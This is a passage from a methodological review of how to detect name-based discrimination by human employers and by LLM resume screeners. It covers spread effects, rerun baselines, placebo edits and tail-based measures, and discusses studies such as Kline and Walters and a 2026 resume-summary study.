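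| 5 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| 7 | 2.3% | 9.1% | 0.25 |

An audit that compares average scores finds no gap between groups A and B. At a cutoff of 7, however, group B passes four times as often because its scores are more spread out. At a cutoff of 3, that spread puts more of group B's scores below the cutoff, so group A passes more often.

The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised this problem in 1993 as a criticism of field experiments on employers. Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, sets out their argument. An employer interviews anyone whose expected productivity exceeds a standard, c. Productivity depends partly on the qualifications in the application, X, which the researchers make equal for everyone, and partly on things the application does not show. Those hidden factors have the same average in both groups but may vary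 more in one of them. Without discrimination, the chance of an interview is

Φ((βX − c) / σ),

where β is the weight of the qualifications and σ is the standard deviation of the hidden factors in the applicant's group.

If the researchers send out weak applications, βX is below c, and a larger σ raises the chance of an interview. An employer would interview only applicants who might be much better than they look, and the more variable group contains more of them. If the applications are strong, the more variable group does worse because more of its members might turn out badly. Researchers could therefore find bias in either direction, depending on the quality of the resumes they wrote, even though the employer holds both groups to the same standard. Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, concludes that such experiments can find discrimination where none exists and hide it where it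 does.

Neumark proposes a correction for experiments that include resumes of different quality. Better qualifications affect the result through β/σ, where β is the value employers place on a qualification and σ is the spread of applicants' hidden qualities. The correction assumes that β is the same for both groups, so a weaker response to a qualification in one group must come from a larger σ. The researcher can then estimate the difference in spread and separate it from any penalty for race. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that a stronger resume helped applicants with White-sounding names more. This could mean that employers thought Black applicants' hidden qualities varied more, or that they gave Black applicants less credit for the same achievements, which would violate the assumption.

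Testers of an LLM evaluator have an easier task because they can see the scores. They can compare the standard deviations of the name groups and calculate selection rates at every cutoff an employer might use. The resumes are identical except for the name, so if a difference in spread is too large to be chance, the names caused it and any gap in selection rates that results from it. Unequal spread may also help explain why the selection rates of the groups of real applicants in Gaebler and colleagues' data switched order when the cutoff moved from 4 to 5, although those applicants also had different qualifications.

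If scores are equally unstable in both name groups, the two score distributions can be identical, in which case comparing the groups at any cutoff will not reveal the instability. This happens in the eight-by-eight example.

### Finding discrimination at individual employers

Audits of human employers show how an average can hide large differences in opposite directions. Heckman reproduces results from audits in which pairs of Black and White testers applied for the same jobs in person. In Denver, only the White tester got the job in 7 of 145 audits, and only the Black tester in 12. But one pair of testers split 5 to 0 in favour of the White tester, and another split 10 to 0 in favour of the Black tester. One tester in a pair may simply have interviewed better. Heckman also notes that the two testers had the same result about 86% of the time in both Chicago and Denver, and argues that such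 data are weak evidence of widespread discrimination.

Kline and Walters (2021), in *Reasonable Doubt*, developed a way to tell whether a small average gap in callbacks comes from many employers who discriminate slightly or a few who discriminate heavily. They assume that each job has one callback probability for White applicants, p(w), and another for Black applicants, p(b), and they define discrimination as any difference between the two. With only two applications from each group per job, chance affects the results too much to measure the gap at any single job, but data from many jobs are enough to estimate how much the gap varies between them.

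To see why, write W₁ and W₂ for the results of the two White applications and B₁ and B₂ for those of the two Black applications, with 1 for a callback and 0 for none. Then calculate

(W₁ − B₁) × (W₂ − B₂).

Each bracket is a noisy estimate of the same job's gap. If the employer decides on each application independently, the noise in the two brackets is unrelated, so the expected value of the product is (p(w) − p(b))². Averaging the product over all jobs gives the mean squared gap. A square can't be negative, so the gaps of employers who favour different groups no longer cancel out.

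Kline and Walters applied their method to three earlier experiments: Bertrand and Mullainathan's, a later American study of new college graduates, and one from Mexico City that compared men and women.

| Experiment | Average callback gap | Standard deviation of the gap between jobs | Estimated minimum share of jobs that discriminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston and Chicago | 3.1 points in favour of White names | 8.2 points | 13% against Black applicants |
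| US college graduates | 2.6 points in favour of White names | 10.2 points | 17% against Black applicants |
| Mexico City | 3.0 points in favour of women | 17.9 points | 19% against men, 9% against women |

The average gaps were similar in Mexico City and in Boston and Chicago, but the gap varied more than twice as much between jobs in Mexico City. The modest average advantage for women there hid substantial discrimination, with some jobs favoring women and others favoring men. In the study of American graduates, most employers seemed to treat White and Black applicants almost equally, and a few discriminated heavily. In a simple model with two types of employer, about 17% of jobs were with the discriminating type, and the odds of a callback at those jobs were more than 50 times higher for White applicants than for Black ones.

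The overall pattern also makes the results for a single job more informative. Among the graduate jobs where the employer called both White applicants and neither Black applicant, Kline and Walters estimate that at least 85% involved discrimination. The model with two types of employer gives 62%, so the figure depends on the statistical assumptions. Kline and Walters also calculate that a regulator who sent ten applications to each job could identify 7% to 10% of the jobs with discrimination while wrongly investigating fewer than 0.2% of the others.

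The method assumes that an employer's decision on one application doesn't depend on the others. Kline and Walters looked for signs of such dependence and found none, although they doubt the assumption would hold if researchers sent an employer many more applications. The assumption is easier to meet with an LLM, which can score each application in a separate query. An auditor could apply the method to a matched set of resumes instead of a job, running each version twice. The product of the two score differences between versions would then estimate the average squared effect of the name on a resume, without counting independent random variation as an effect. Gao and colleagues' four pairs for each posting could support a similar analysis of whether a model favours White names for some jobs and Black names for others.

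### Whether the measures disagreed in a test of an applicant-tracking system

Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, calculated group-level and instance-level measures on the same data. They tested an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers and ranks resumes by how closely their numbers match the job description's. They ranked 100 candidates for each of five jobs, first with neutral resumes and then with nine variants that added different combinations of gender, age, place of residence, language and disability.

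One study concludes that relying on a few measures would have missed a problem. All nine variants passed on average score change, flip rate and both measures that the study classifies as group fairness. Only the average change in rank raised a concern about bias. Candidates moved by an average of 4.3 to 5.3 places, and one variant, which described an older woman with a disability, exceeded the limit of 5 places.

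This is weak evidence of a disagreement between group-level and instance-level measures. The flip rate is an instance-level measure and it passed, while the "impact ratio" was not a comparison of selection rates. It measured how many of the original top ten candidates were still in the top ten after the change. For a top ten drawn from 100 candidates, if a share R keep their places, then 10 × (1 − R) candidates drop out and the same number come in, so the flip rate is

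0.2 × (1 − R).

The reported values of R ran from 0.84 to 0.92. These give flip rates of 3.2% and 1.6%, the same range the study reports, because the two measures contain the same information. A true impact ratio would have been 1 for every variant, since the researchers ranked candidates only against others with the same variant, so ten out of 100 always reached the top ten.

The choice of denominator also affects how serious the result looks. A flip rate of 3.2% is below the study's limit of 5%, but it counts all 100 candidates, most of whom were never close to the top ten. An R of 0.84 means 16% of the candidates originally on the shortlist lost their places. The average change in rank has a similar problem, because a move from 60th to 65th place counts as much as one from 8th to 13th, even though only the second makes a candidate lose an interview.

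The changes in rank may also have little to do with demographic traits. An LLM rewrote each resume to create the variants, and small wording changes can reorder candidates with similar scores. Yashwant and colleagues ran the test once and report no placebo edit, such as a rewrite that added no demographic information, so there is no baseline for the shift of four or five places.

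## Telling a name effect from run-to-run variation

The simplest baseline for a name test is to submit the same resume again under the same name, because an LLM evaluator may return a different score the second time. Kusner and colleagues' Definition 5 compares distributions of predictions, so a single score that changes with the name is not enough to show a violation. Testers also need to know how much the scores for each name vary across repeated runs.

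### Why the same resume gets different scores

An LLM writes its answer one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. At ordinary temperature settings the pick is partly random, so if the model assigns a probability of 60% to "7" and 35% to "6", repeated runs will return both scores. When the model writes out its reasoning first, a random choice early in the text can also change everything that follows.

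Commercial services often don't give repeatable answers, even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and that the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The same resume can therefore go through slightly different arithmetic at busy and quiet times. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that these differences can change the chosen token when the top two are almost tied.

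Fixing the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, does not solve this problem. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) cites He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, who argue that the calculations are often perfectly repeatable for a given batch, and that the user sees variation because the batch changes. A tester who runs a model on their own computer can control the batch, but a customer of a hosted service usually can't.

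Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured how much a model's medical decisions vary from run to run. They gave models 16 invented patient cases and asked for six yes/no decisions on each, such as whether to admit the patient. At temperature zero, three of the four models they ran on their own machine repeated every decision. The fourth model's decisions differed in 2.7% of comparisons, down from 23.8% at its default setting. A model on a commercial service still gave different decisions in 2.3% of comparisons at temperature zero.

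Their main model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave different answers in 8.7% of comparisons between runs at its default setting. Nearly all of this variation came from a few difficult decisions. In 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, the model gave the same answer in all ten runs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found a similar pattern in the numerical errors, which were negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 but substantial for those between 0.2 and 0.8. In hiring, scores for borderline applicants are therefore likely to vary the most, and a baseline measured on obviously strong or weak resumes would understate that variation.

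A baseline from one system is also a poor guide to another. Bellibatlu and colleagues found average disagreement rates from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models, with no clear relation to model size or maker.

### Why a flip rate near the baseline does not prove fairness

Suppose an evaluator passes an applicant in a share p of runs under one name and a share q under another. Two runs under the first name disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two under the second with probability 2q(1 − q). Bellibatlu and colleagues show that one run under each name will disagree with probability

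½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)².

The first part is the average of the two rerun rates. The name effect, p − q, enters only as a square, so even a substantial effect can be hard to see. If the applicant passes 50% of the time under one name and 60% under the other, the average rerun rate is 49% and the flip rate between names is 50%, so the difference of ten percentage points adds only one point to the flip rate.

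Measuring the baseline under only one name can hide an effect completely. If the pass rates are 60% and 80%, reruns under the first name disagree 48% of the time, but runs under different names disagree only 44% of the time, so changing the name seems to make the model more consistent. Reruns under the second name disagree 32% of the time, so the correct baseline is the average of the two rerun rates, 40%. The excess of 4 points is the square of the 20-point effect (0.2² = 0.04).

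A signed comparison such as McNemar's test avoids the square because it tests the difference in pass rates directly, and it needs only one run per version. But opposite effects on different resumes still cancel, and detecting an effect on one applicant takes many runs. A tester needs nearly 400 runs under each name for an 80% chance of detecting a shift in pass rate from 50% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level.

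### From identical reruns to different name groups

Reruns show how much scores vary when the text stays the same, but even an edit with no demographic meaning can change a score. Testers can separate the possible causes with a series of comparisons.

| Comparison | What changes | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Identical rerun | Nothing | Variation from random sampling and computer arithmetic |
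| Typo or formatting edit | A few characters or spaces | Sensitivity to the exact text |
| Another name from the same name group | The name, but not the race or gender it signals | Reactions to particular names, including their spelling and rarity |
| Name from a different name group | The name and the race or gender it signals | An effect of the group signal, or of something else that differs between the groups, such as social class |

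Every comparison includes the rerun variation from the first row, so what matters is how much more the scores change in the later rows. Suppose that, for one resume, rerun variation has a standard deviation of σ, the effects of individual names within a group have a standard deviation of τ, and the two groups' averages differ by γ. If these sources are independent, the average squared difference between two scores is:

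- 2σ² for identical reruns
- 2σ² + 2τ² for two names from the same group
- 2σ² + 2τ² + γ² for names from different groups

Subtracting the second line from the third leaves γ², the squared group effect for that resume. Averaging γ² over many resumes would reveal a model that favours one group on some resumes and the other group on others, much as Kline and Walters's method does for employers. With σ = 1, τ = 0.5 and γ = 0.5 on a ten-point scale, the three lines equal 2, 2.5 and 2.75. Subtracting only the rerun value from the third line would leave 0.75, a third of which comes from the group effect.

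*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) uses parts of this approach. It includes two names per group, so that one unusual name isn't mistaken for a group effect, and compares versions of a case that share a random seed. It also states the smallest effect the audit could have detected, so readers can judge how much weight to give a finding of no difference.

The second row of the table can greatly change the conclusion. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. Rewording one sentence without changing its meaning altered 14.1% of answers. The 0.8-point gap between these rates is small enough to be chance.

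They also reanalysed an earlier study in which two Llama models gave medical advice on messages edited for gender or writing style. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than reruns did, but in 12 of those 14, the change was not significantly larger than the effect of rewording. A tester who compared the edits only with reruns would have attributed most of these changes to gender or style.

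A placebo edit should change about as much text as the edit it is compared with. For one question about whether patients could manage at home, rewording 5% of the text changed about 6% of answers, and rewording 60% changed about 14%. A name is a tiny part of a resume, so comparing a name swap with a thorough rewrite could make a real name effect look like ordinary sensitivity to wording. A typo or another name of similar length is a fairer comparison. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that rewording can accidentally change the meaning, which makes the baseline too high.

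Their method does find bias when the signal is strong. They asked Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described professors or nurses. Changing the subject to a woman moved the model towards "nurse" by about half a unit of log-odds, far more consistently than chance would explain. But this changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording did, because most biographies were far from the boundary between the two answers. A resume model could likewise give lower scores to resumes with one group of names while changing hardly any decisions at a particular cutoff.

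### Reruns and demographic edits in four hiring models

In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of rerunning a model with the effect of demographic edits, using 572 real resumes for 11 jobs. They tested two LLMs, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, and two "decision models", JEV and Laya, which give a probability for each of a fixed set of answers and write no text. Each model rated every resume on seven criteria, such as required skills and relevant experience, and a formula combined the ratings into a score from 0 to 100.

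The researchers first scored every unchanged resume seven times. They averaged each resume's scores, took the top five for each job as the reference shortlist, and counted how many of those five were missing from each run's own top five. For the demographic test, they added one line to the top of a resume, either stating a gender, ethnicity or region of origin, or giving a name that signalled one. They then counted how many of the original top five dropped out. The ranges in the table cover all the groups tested.

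| Model | Standard deviation of scores across reruns | Top-five places changed by reruns | Top-five candidates excluded after demographic edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.11 | 29.6% | 24.5–50.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.43 | 18.3% | 3.7–14.8% |
| JEV | 0.50 | 2.9% | 0.0–8.2% |
| Laya | 0.00 | 0.0% | 11.8–23.5% |

Almost a third of GPT-6 Luna's shortlist changed from run to run, but only 5.6% of its "fit" and "not fit" labels changed when the researchers set the cutoff at a score of 50. Shortlists vary more than labels, partly because the LLMs' coarse ratings produced many ties near fifth place. The researchers could not set the temperature to zero because both LLMs accept only the default temperature when they use reasoning.

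The last two columns of the table measure different things. A rerun gives every candidate a new score, so someone can lose a place because a rival's score rose, whereas the demographic test rescores only the edited resume and keeps the rivals' scores fixed. This probably explains why GPT-6.1 Sol's shortlist seems to change less after an edit than after a rerun with no edit. One reference shortlist is also more stable because it comes from an average of seven runs, while the other comes from a single run. A better baseline would rescore one unedited resume at a time against the same fixed rival scores.

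The demographic edits also did not significantly change either LLM's average scores or ranks, but the test was much less sensitive for GPT-6 Luna than for JEV. With one run per version and 572 resumes, rerun variation alone gives the difference between two groups a margin of error of about half a point for GPT-6 Luna, compared with about 0.06 points for JEV. JEV scored resumes stating Black ethnicity 0.20 points higher than those stating White ethnicity, a statistically significant difference. The test would probably have missed a gap of that size in GPT-6 Luna's scores.

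JEV's effects were small. The largest, 0.37 points, favoured resumes that stated an African origin over those that stated a North American one. Adding a White name removed 8.2% of the candidates from its shortlists, and adding a Black name removed 3.6%. The original resumes had no names, so both figures include the effect of adding any name, and the difference between them is a better guide to the effect of race. That difference amounts to a few candidates across the 11 shortlists.

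Laya gave exactly the same scores in all seven runs and still dropped 11.8% to 23.5% of its shortlisted candidates after a one-line edit. A deterministic model may still score two almost identical texts very differently. Most of the edits lowered the candidate by one or two ranks, including those that added a White or male name. Much of the change may therefore have come from the extra line itself and not from the demographic information. Adding a line with no demographic meaning would have tested this. In a separate test, Laya was barely better than chance at identifying suitable candidates, so its consistency is weak evidence of its quality.

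A model like Laya always gives the same version of a resume the same score, so a single changed score is enough to show that two versions have different score distributions. It does not show that race or gender caused the difference.

Ul Haq and colleagues used only two names per group in most of their name tests. If the effects of individual names have standard deviation τ, the random gap they create between two groups has standard deviation τ√(2/2) = τ. The significance tests account for the choice of resumes but not the choice of names, so JEV's significant name effects may not apply to other names. GPT-6 Luna, one of the models tested, also generated the names. The abstract mentions a baseline made from typos and name substitutions, but the results use only identical reruns. All the resumes were in English, and each occupation had one job description.

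Cost is not a good reason to leave out reruns. At the prices Ul Haq and colleagues report, seven runs of all 572 resumes cost about $3 with GPT-6 Luna and $39 with GPT-6.1 Sol.

### Typos, spacing and names in resume ranking

Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, ran every comparison in the table except the identical rerun. They tested four embedding models that rank resumes against a job posting. The data included 525 resumes written by an LLM and 1,175 real ones. They used 100 first names for each of four groups (Black women, Black men, White women and White men), all with the surname Williams.

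In one study, changing the race or gender signalled by the name on an LLM-written resume caused an average of 46% of the top five resumes to drop out of the top five. Resumes dropped out at very similar rates when names were replaced with others from the same group that appear about as often in a large collection of training text. Most of the instability therefore seems to come from changing the name at all.

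Edits that left the name unchanged also had large effects, though usually smaller than those of changing the name. The researchers either replaced ten characters with neighbouring keys to imitate typos or replaced line breaks with spaces. With the model mistral-embed, the spacing edit removed 73% of the top five resumes, more than changing the name did. Embedding models don't pick words at random, so rerun variation is unlikely to explain these figures.

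The similar totals do not rule out bias, because they don't distinguish the direction of the name change. In mistral-embed, changing a man's name to a woman's removed 63% of the top five LLM-written resumes, while changing a woman's name to a man's removed only 28%. General sensitivity to names would affect both changes about equally, so the model seems to have been unstable and also to have favoured men's names. The other three models tended to favour women's names.

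Seshadri and colleagues also had six LLMs summarise each version of a resume five times, and compared features of the summaries such as reading ease and how positive the wording was. Five of the six models produced significant differences between racial groups, and the worst did so in an average of 17% of comparisons. Differences between genders were close to zero. The researchers ran the placebo edits only on the ranking models, so it is unclear how much the summaries would have differed between two names from the same group.

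### Matching the number of names and reruns

Even if names have no effect, eight scores will usually have a wider range than two. For independent, normally distributed scores, the expected range is 1.13 standard deviations for two scores and 2.85 for eight.

With GPT-6 Luna's standard deviation of 4.11 points, two reruns would differ by 4.6 points on average, and the scores for eight names with no effect would have an average range of 11.7 points. An auditor who compared these figures would wrongly conclude that changing the name makes the scores two and a half times as variable. The auditor needs to compare the range over eight names with the range over eight reruns of a single version.

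The problem also affects yes/no decisions. If an applicant passes 95% of the time regardless of the name, two runs disagree 9.5% of the time, while eight runs contain at least one disagreement 34% of the time. The flip rate avoids this because it averages over pairs, so its expected value does not depend on the number of versions. The average absolute difference between pairs of scores has the same advantage.

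Real scores are often whole numbers and may include occasional extreme values, so actual reruns are a safer baseline than the constants 1.13 and 2.85. Testers also need to produce the baseline scores the same way as the scores for each name. If each name's score is an average of five runs, for instance, each baseline score should be too.

A tester who has run every name several times can use a permutation test. With eight names and five runs each, they calculate the range of the eight average scores, shuffle the resume's 40 scores at random among the names, and calculate the range again. Repeating the shuffle many times shows how large the range would be if names had no effect. The test needs several runs per name because shuffling eight single scores would not change their range.

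*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) shows how hard it is to interpret large individual gaps without such a baseline. Roy and colleagues tested four LLMs on 210 resumes for 14 jobs in India. They ran each resume 20 times at temperature zero because the answers varied between calls, but they do not report the size of that variation.

The researchers made 80 versions of each resume, using surnames from officially protected castes and tribes or from other groups. Average scores did not differ significantly between the two sets of surnames, but some individual scores were far apart. GPT-OSS-120B gave an IT resume 85 under both Pooja Nadar, whose surname belongs to a protected group, and Pooja Duraisamy. After the researchers removed two required qualifications, it gave the resume 55 under Nadar and 78 under Duraisamy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave a surgeon's resume 30 under a protected surname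 and 70 under an unprotected one. The gap was reversed when Nemotron-3-Ultra scored a legal resume, with 78 under the protected surname and 55 under the other.

Roy and colleagues picked these examples after seeing the results, and they do not state how many runs each score represents. Even with no name effect, the highest and lowest of 80 scores would differ by nearly five standard deviations on average, or about 24 points if reruns of one version had a standard deviation of 5 points. That could explain the 23-point gap, but the 40-point gap would need a noisier model or a less typical set of scores. Rerunning both versions in each example, perhaps 20 times each, would show whether the gaps persist. This comparison should exclude the original scores, which the researchers selected for being far apart.

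In a separate test of US names, Nemotron-3-Ultra had 29 significant differences between combinations of ethnicity and gender, and the other three models had none. On the same surgeon's resume, Nemotron-3-Ultra's median score was 78 for Hispanic men's names and 85 for South Asian women's names.

### Comparing whole sets of outputs

Another approach is to collect many outputs for each name group and compare the two sets. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens*, call their version "group counterfactual fairness". A model satisfies it if

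E[T(M(X | G′), M(X | G″))] ≤ ε.

Here M(X | G′) is a set of answers to question X when names or other details signal group G′, and M(X | G″) is the corresponding set for G″. T measures the difference between the two sets, E is the expected value, and ε is the largest difference the tester will tolerate. The criterion compares sets, so a single unusual answer does not count as a violation.

The researchers designed their method, FiSCo, for long written answers, so it could also be applied to resume summaries. With ten answers from each group, it works as follows:

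1. Another LLM splits each answer into separate claims.
2. For each pair of answers, it checks how many of the claims in one answer the other supports. The share of supported claims is the pair's similarity.
3. The method averages the similarity of the 100 pairs that contain one answer from each group, and of the 90 pairs that contain two answers from the same group.
4. A t-test checks whether the two averages differ. If answers from different groups are less alike than answers from the same group, the method reports bias.

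The pairs within each group show how much results ordinarily vary, including between names in the same group. In a test with 82 questions and known differences between the people described, FiSCo was right 70% of the time about whether two sets of answers described the same kind of person. The next best method was right 67% of the time, so neither is reliable enough to decide a single case.

The t-test also treats the 190 pairs as independent, although they come from only 20 answers. This makes the result look more precise than it is, as with the 28 pairs formed by eight names. Shuffling the 20 answers between the groups and recalculating the averages would give a more trustworthy p-value.

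Averaging over pairs can also hide rare but serious differences. Suppose each group has ten answers, and any two ordinary answers have a similarity of 0.8, but one answer from group B has a similarity of only 0.2 to every other answer. That answer appears in 10 of the 100 pairs between groups and 9 of the 90 pairs within groups. Both averages are therefore 0.74, and the method finds no difference.

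Collecting more answers helps only a little. If 10% of all answers for group B were unusual in this way, and none for group A, the average similarity would be 0.740 between groups and 0.743 within them. This difference is tiny because it depends on the square of the share of unusual answers, much as a flip rate depends on the square of the name effect. Yet one in ten applicants from group B might receive a summary unlike anything written for group A. To find such cases, testers need to look at the largest differences as well as the average.

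## Large score changes in a small share of resumes: the 2026 resume summary study

In *Bias in the Tails*, published in April 2026, Nghiem and colleagues searched directly for rare, large differences. They compared nearly a million resume summaries and concluded that a different name can greatly alter how a model describes a few applicants, even though no name group gains or loses on average. They also had models score the summaries and found that the altered descriptions led to different hiring scores. The study is large enough to detect rare changes, but its design makes it hard to tell how many came from the race or gender the names signal.

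### Nearly a million summaries

Nghiem and colleagues invented applicants with realistic careers, using sequences of jobs from *OpenResume* (2025), a dataset of anonymised and synthetic resumes. They described each job with four tasks copied word for word from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, such as "Coordinate installation of software system" for a software developer. Every applicant had a bachelor's degree. The resulting 1,073 resumes covered 232 job titles. The researchers wrote most of the resumes out five times with different tasks, making 5,118 texts, and paired each text with three real postings from online job boards.

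Each matched set had eight names, one man's and one woman's for each of four racial groups. All applicants in a group shared one surname: Schwartz for White applicants, Washington for Black, Vazquez for Hispanic and Yang for Asian. The first names came from a list of 320 that Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024) compiled for *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, a study in which GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 tended to prefer candidates with White women's names. In voter or mortgage records, at least 90% of the people with each first name belonged to the intended racial group.

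Four models from 2024 summarised the resumes: GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI hosts, and Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which the researchers ran on their own hardware. Each model summarised every version twice, with a different random seed each time. That makes 982,656 summaries (5,118 texts × 3 postings × 8 names × 4 models × 2 runs).

The prompt asked for four-sentence summaries. The first three sentences could only report tasks from the resume, and the fourth explained how the applicant's experience suited the job. The prompt also told the models to leave out the name and to write "the applicant" and "they". The first name was omitted from 99.6% of summaries, and none contained the surname or a gendered pronoun. When a summary omits the name, a reader who hasn't seen the resume can be influenced by the name only through what the model wrote. After the researchers removed badly formatted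 summaries and incomplete matched sets, 928,568 summaries were left. Formatting problems were equally common in every name group, so removing these summaries did not create differences between the groups.

The summaries' average length and positivity were almost the same across name groups. Length differed by less than one word, and positivity by about 0.01 or less on a scale from −1 to 1. Word choice varied more. Nghiem and colleagues measured the overlap between two summaries as the number of distinct words that appear in both divided by the number that appear in either. For the three models they ran on their own hardware, changing the name reduced the overlap by 0.02 to 0.07 more than rerunning the model with the same name did. For GPT-4o-mini, the extra reduction was 0.01 or less.

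The study attributes the instability mainly to the fourth sentence, where the model gives its opinion, but word overlap fell at least as much in the third sentence, which was supposed to be factual. For Qwen, the extra reduction was 0.070 in the third sentence and 0.050 in the fourth. For the other two models, it was almost equal in both. The factual sentences mostly remained accurate even when the wording changed. One of the researchers checked 50 that an automatic fact-checker had doubted, and judged 40 to be fair paraphrases and three to contain invented facts. Since the study measured agency and subjectivity only in the fourth sentence, it can't establish that opinions are more sensitive to names than factual descriptions are.

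### How the study defines a large change

The researchers gave each fourth sentence two scores from 0 to 1. Its agency score came from a trained classifier and estimates how far the sentence presents the applicant as someone who takes the initiative. Its subjectivity score came from a program that looks up words in a list and estimates how much the sentence expresses opinion. To find unusually large changes in either score, they used reruns as the baseline:

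1. Compare the two runs of each version, which have the same name and the same resume, and record the absolute difference between their scores.
2. Set the tail cutoff, τ, at the 95th percentile of these differences, so that about 5% of reruns differ by more than τ.
3. Compare summaries written under different names with the same seed, and count how often they differ by more than τ.
4. Divide this share by the corresponding share for reruns.

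Writing s(n, 1) and s(n, 2) for the scores of the two runs under name n, the result is

P(|s(n, 1) − s(n′, 1)| > τ) / P(|s(n, 1) − s(n, 2)| > τ).

Nghiem and colleagues call this the across/within ratio. A ratio of 1 means that large changes are as common between names as between reruns, and a ratio of 2 means they are twice as common between names. The table gives the results for agency. Each model has 28 pairs of name groups, and the last two columns describe the pair with the highest ratio.

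| Model | Average difference between reruns | Tail cutoff (τ) | Average ratio | Highest ratio | Average difference between names in that pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.079 | 0.327 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 0.081 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.054 | 0.282 | 1.33 | 1.51 | 0.077 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.036 | 0.227 | 1.47 | 1.76 | 0.063 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.025 | 0.169 | 1.68 | 1.93 | 0.048 |

Gemma's highest ratio was for Asian men's and White women's names. Their agency scores differed by more than the cutoff in 9.6% of comparisons, against 5% for reruns. The Asian man's name had the higher score in 4.6% of comparisons and the White woman's in 5.0%, so the large changes went almost equally in both directions. For every model and name group, the group's names received the higher agency score in 48% to 52% of the large changes involving that group. This balance is the study's main evidence that the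 instability is symmetric.

A model can have a low ratio and still produce unstable summaries. GPT-4o-mini has the lowest ratio but the largest average difference between names, because its agency scores also changed a great deal when the name stayed the same. Gemma would have described an applicant more consistently, even though changing the name had a larger effect relative to a rerun for Gemma than for GPT-4o-mini.

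Gemma's baseline is low partly because the researchers set the temperature to zero, so only small differences in the computer's arithmetic could change its answers between runs. Gemma's agency score was identical in 77% of reruns, compared with 28% for GPT-4o-mini. Any edit to a resume, even a typo, changes Gemma's calculations in a way that most reruns do not. This could raise the ratio well above 1 even if the model did not react to race or gender. Similarly, Laya gave identical scores on every rerun but still dropped candidates after a one-line edit.

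### Whether the effect is confined to the tail

A new name seems to make score differences of all sizes more common, in about the same proportion, although the study's title suggests that names matter mainly in extreme cases. For Gemma's most affected pair, the published average difference between names was 1.93 times the average difference between reruns, and the ratio for large changes was the same. The two ratios were also close for Llama (1.74 and 1.76), Qwen (1.44 and 1.51) and GPT-4o-mini (1.03 and 1.06). Large changes are rare because most agency scores barely move, whether the tester changes the name or reruns the model.

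Nghiem and colleagues repeated the analysis with cutoffs from the 50th to the 99th percentile to check whether their result depended on using the 95th. From the 90th percentile upwards, the ratios for Gemma, Llama and Qwen stayed the same or rose as the cutoff became stricter. The researchers take this as confirmation that the effect is concentrated in the tail. The check shows that the excess over reruns doesn't depend on one cutoff. But the ratio would also stay the same at every cutoff if names made differences of every size more common in the same proportion, so only a clear rise would indicate that names have a disproportionate effect on extreme cases.

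The 2026 resume summary study also found that, for three models, the pairs of name groups with the highest ratios were much the same at each cutoff. For each of these models, at least eight of the ten pairs with the highest agency ratios stayed in the top ten when the cutoff moved from the 95th to the 99th percentile. For GPT-4o-mini, only three did, as one would expect if its ranking were mostly noise. Some of this agreement is automatic, because every difference above the 99th percentile is also above the 95th. Comparing rankings from separate halves of the resumes would be a stronger test.

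The ratios for subjectivity scores were similar, with a high of 1.98 for Gemma. But the subjectivity score did not change in 95% of Gemma's reruns, so the cutoff was only 0.042 and almost any change counted as large. Nghiem and colleagues warn readers to keep this in mind when interpreting Gemma's ratio.

### What a large difference in wording looks like

Two of Gemma's summaries for a professorship in agricultural science show that a small change in wording can greatly change the score. Under an Asian woman's name, the fourth sentence matched the applicant's experience to the job's emphasis on "student mentorship, curriculum development, research, and collaboration." Under a Hispanic woman's name, it described "experience in teaching, advising, and research" as meeting the requirements of the post. The classifier gave the first of these sentences an agency score of 0.92 and the second 0.04,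 close to the largest possible gap. Both sentences are favourable and mention much the same work. The first hardly portrays a more active person, though a recruiter might prefer it because it is more specific.

In another example, Llama summarised an application for a chief executive's job. The sentence under an Asian woman's name mentioned the ability to "direct staff", and the classifier scored it 0.08. The sentence under a Black man's name listed "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability", and the classifier scored it 0.90. Directing staff is surely a sign of agency, so the low score reflects the classifier's behaviour more than the summary's content.

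The subjectivity program is even more sensitive to single words. Llama wrote two almost identical sentences about an electrical engineer, but only one ended by calling the applicant's abilities "key responsibilities of the role". That sentence scored 1 for subjectivity, and the other scored 0.

The researchers read the 100 pairs with the largest gaps for each model and described the differences as often subtle. They argued that small changes in phrasing can still matter if they affect an employer's decision, and they tested this by having LLMs score the summaries.

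### Hiring scores for resumes and summaries

In the hiring simulation, Gemma and GPT-4o-mini, which the study calls judges, each acted as a hiring manager and rated applicants from 1 to 10 on competence, agency and overall fit for the job. They rated 5,000 matched sets in each of three conditions, reading the whole resume, all four sentences of the summary, or only the fourth sentence. The main results use summaries that Gemma wrote. The flip rates in the table use a minimum fit score of 6 and are averaged over the 28 pairs of names in each set.

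| Judge | What it read | Average score range | Range of 2 points or more | Flip rate |
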